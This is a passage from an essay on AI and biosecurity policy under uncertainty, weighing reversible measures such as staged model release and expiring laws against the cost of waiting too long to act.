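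Until the evidence comes, it makes sense to prefer choices that can be undone. *Radical Optionality* describes how governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and lose the chance to act if they wait too long. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, recommends rules that help people gather the right information and limit the damage from mistakes. A company can offer a model through its own servers before publishing the files, and a legislature can pass a restriction that expires after two years unless renewed.

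Better detection and emergency response can still go wrong, although some experts at the federation's meeting called them "no-regret" measures. BioWatch, an American programme of detectors meant to find germs released in cities, has often raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes, and people came to trust it less.

Keeping options open is also of little use unless someone eventually acts on them. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that safety advocates had concentrated on measures that preserve options or provide warning, such as transparency laws, and that "these are not enough". If models improve every few months and a large laboratory trial takes most of a year, a government that always waits for the next trial's results will never act.
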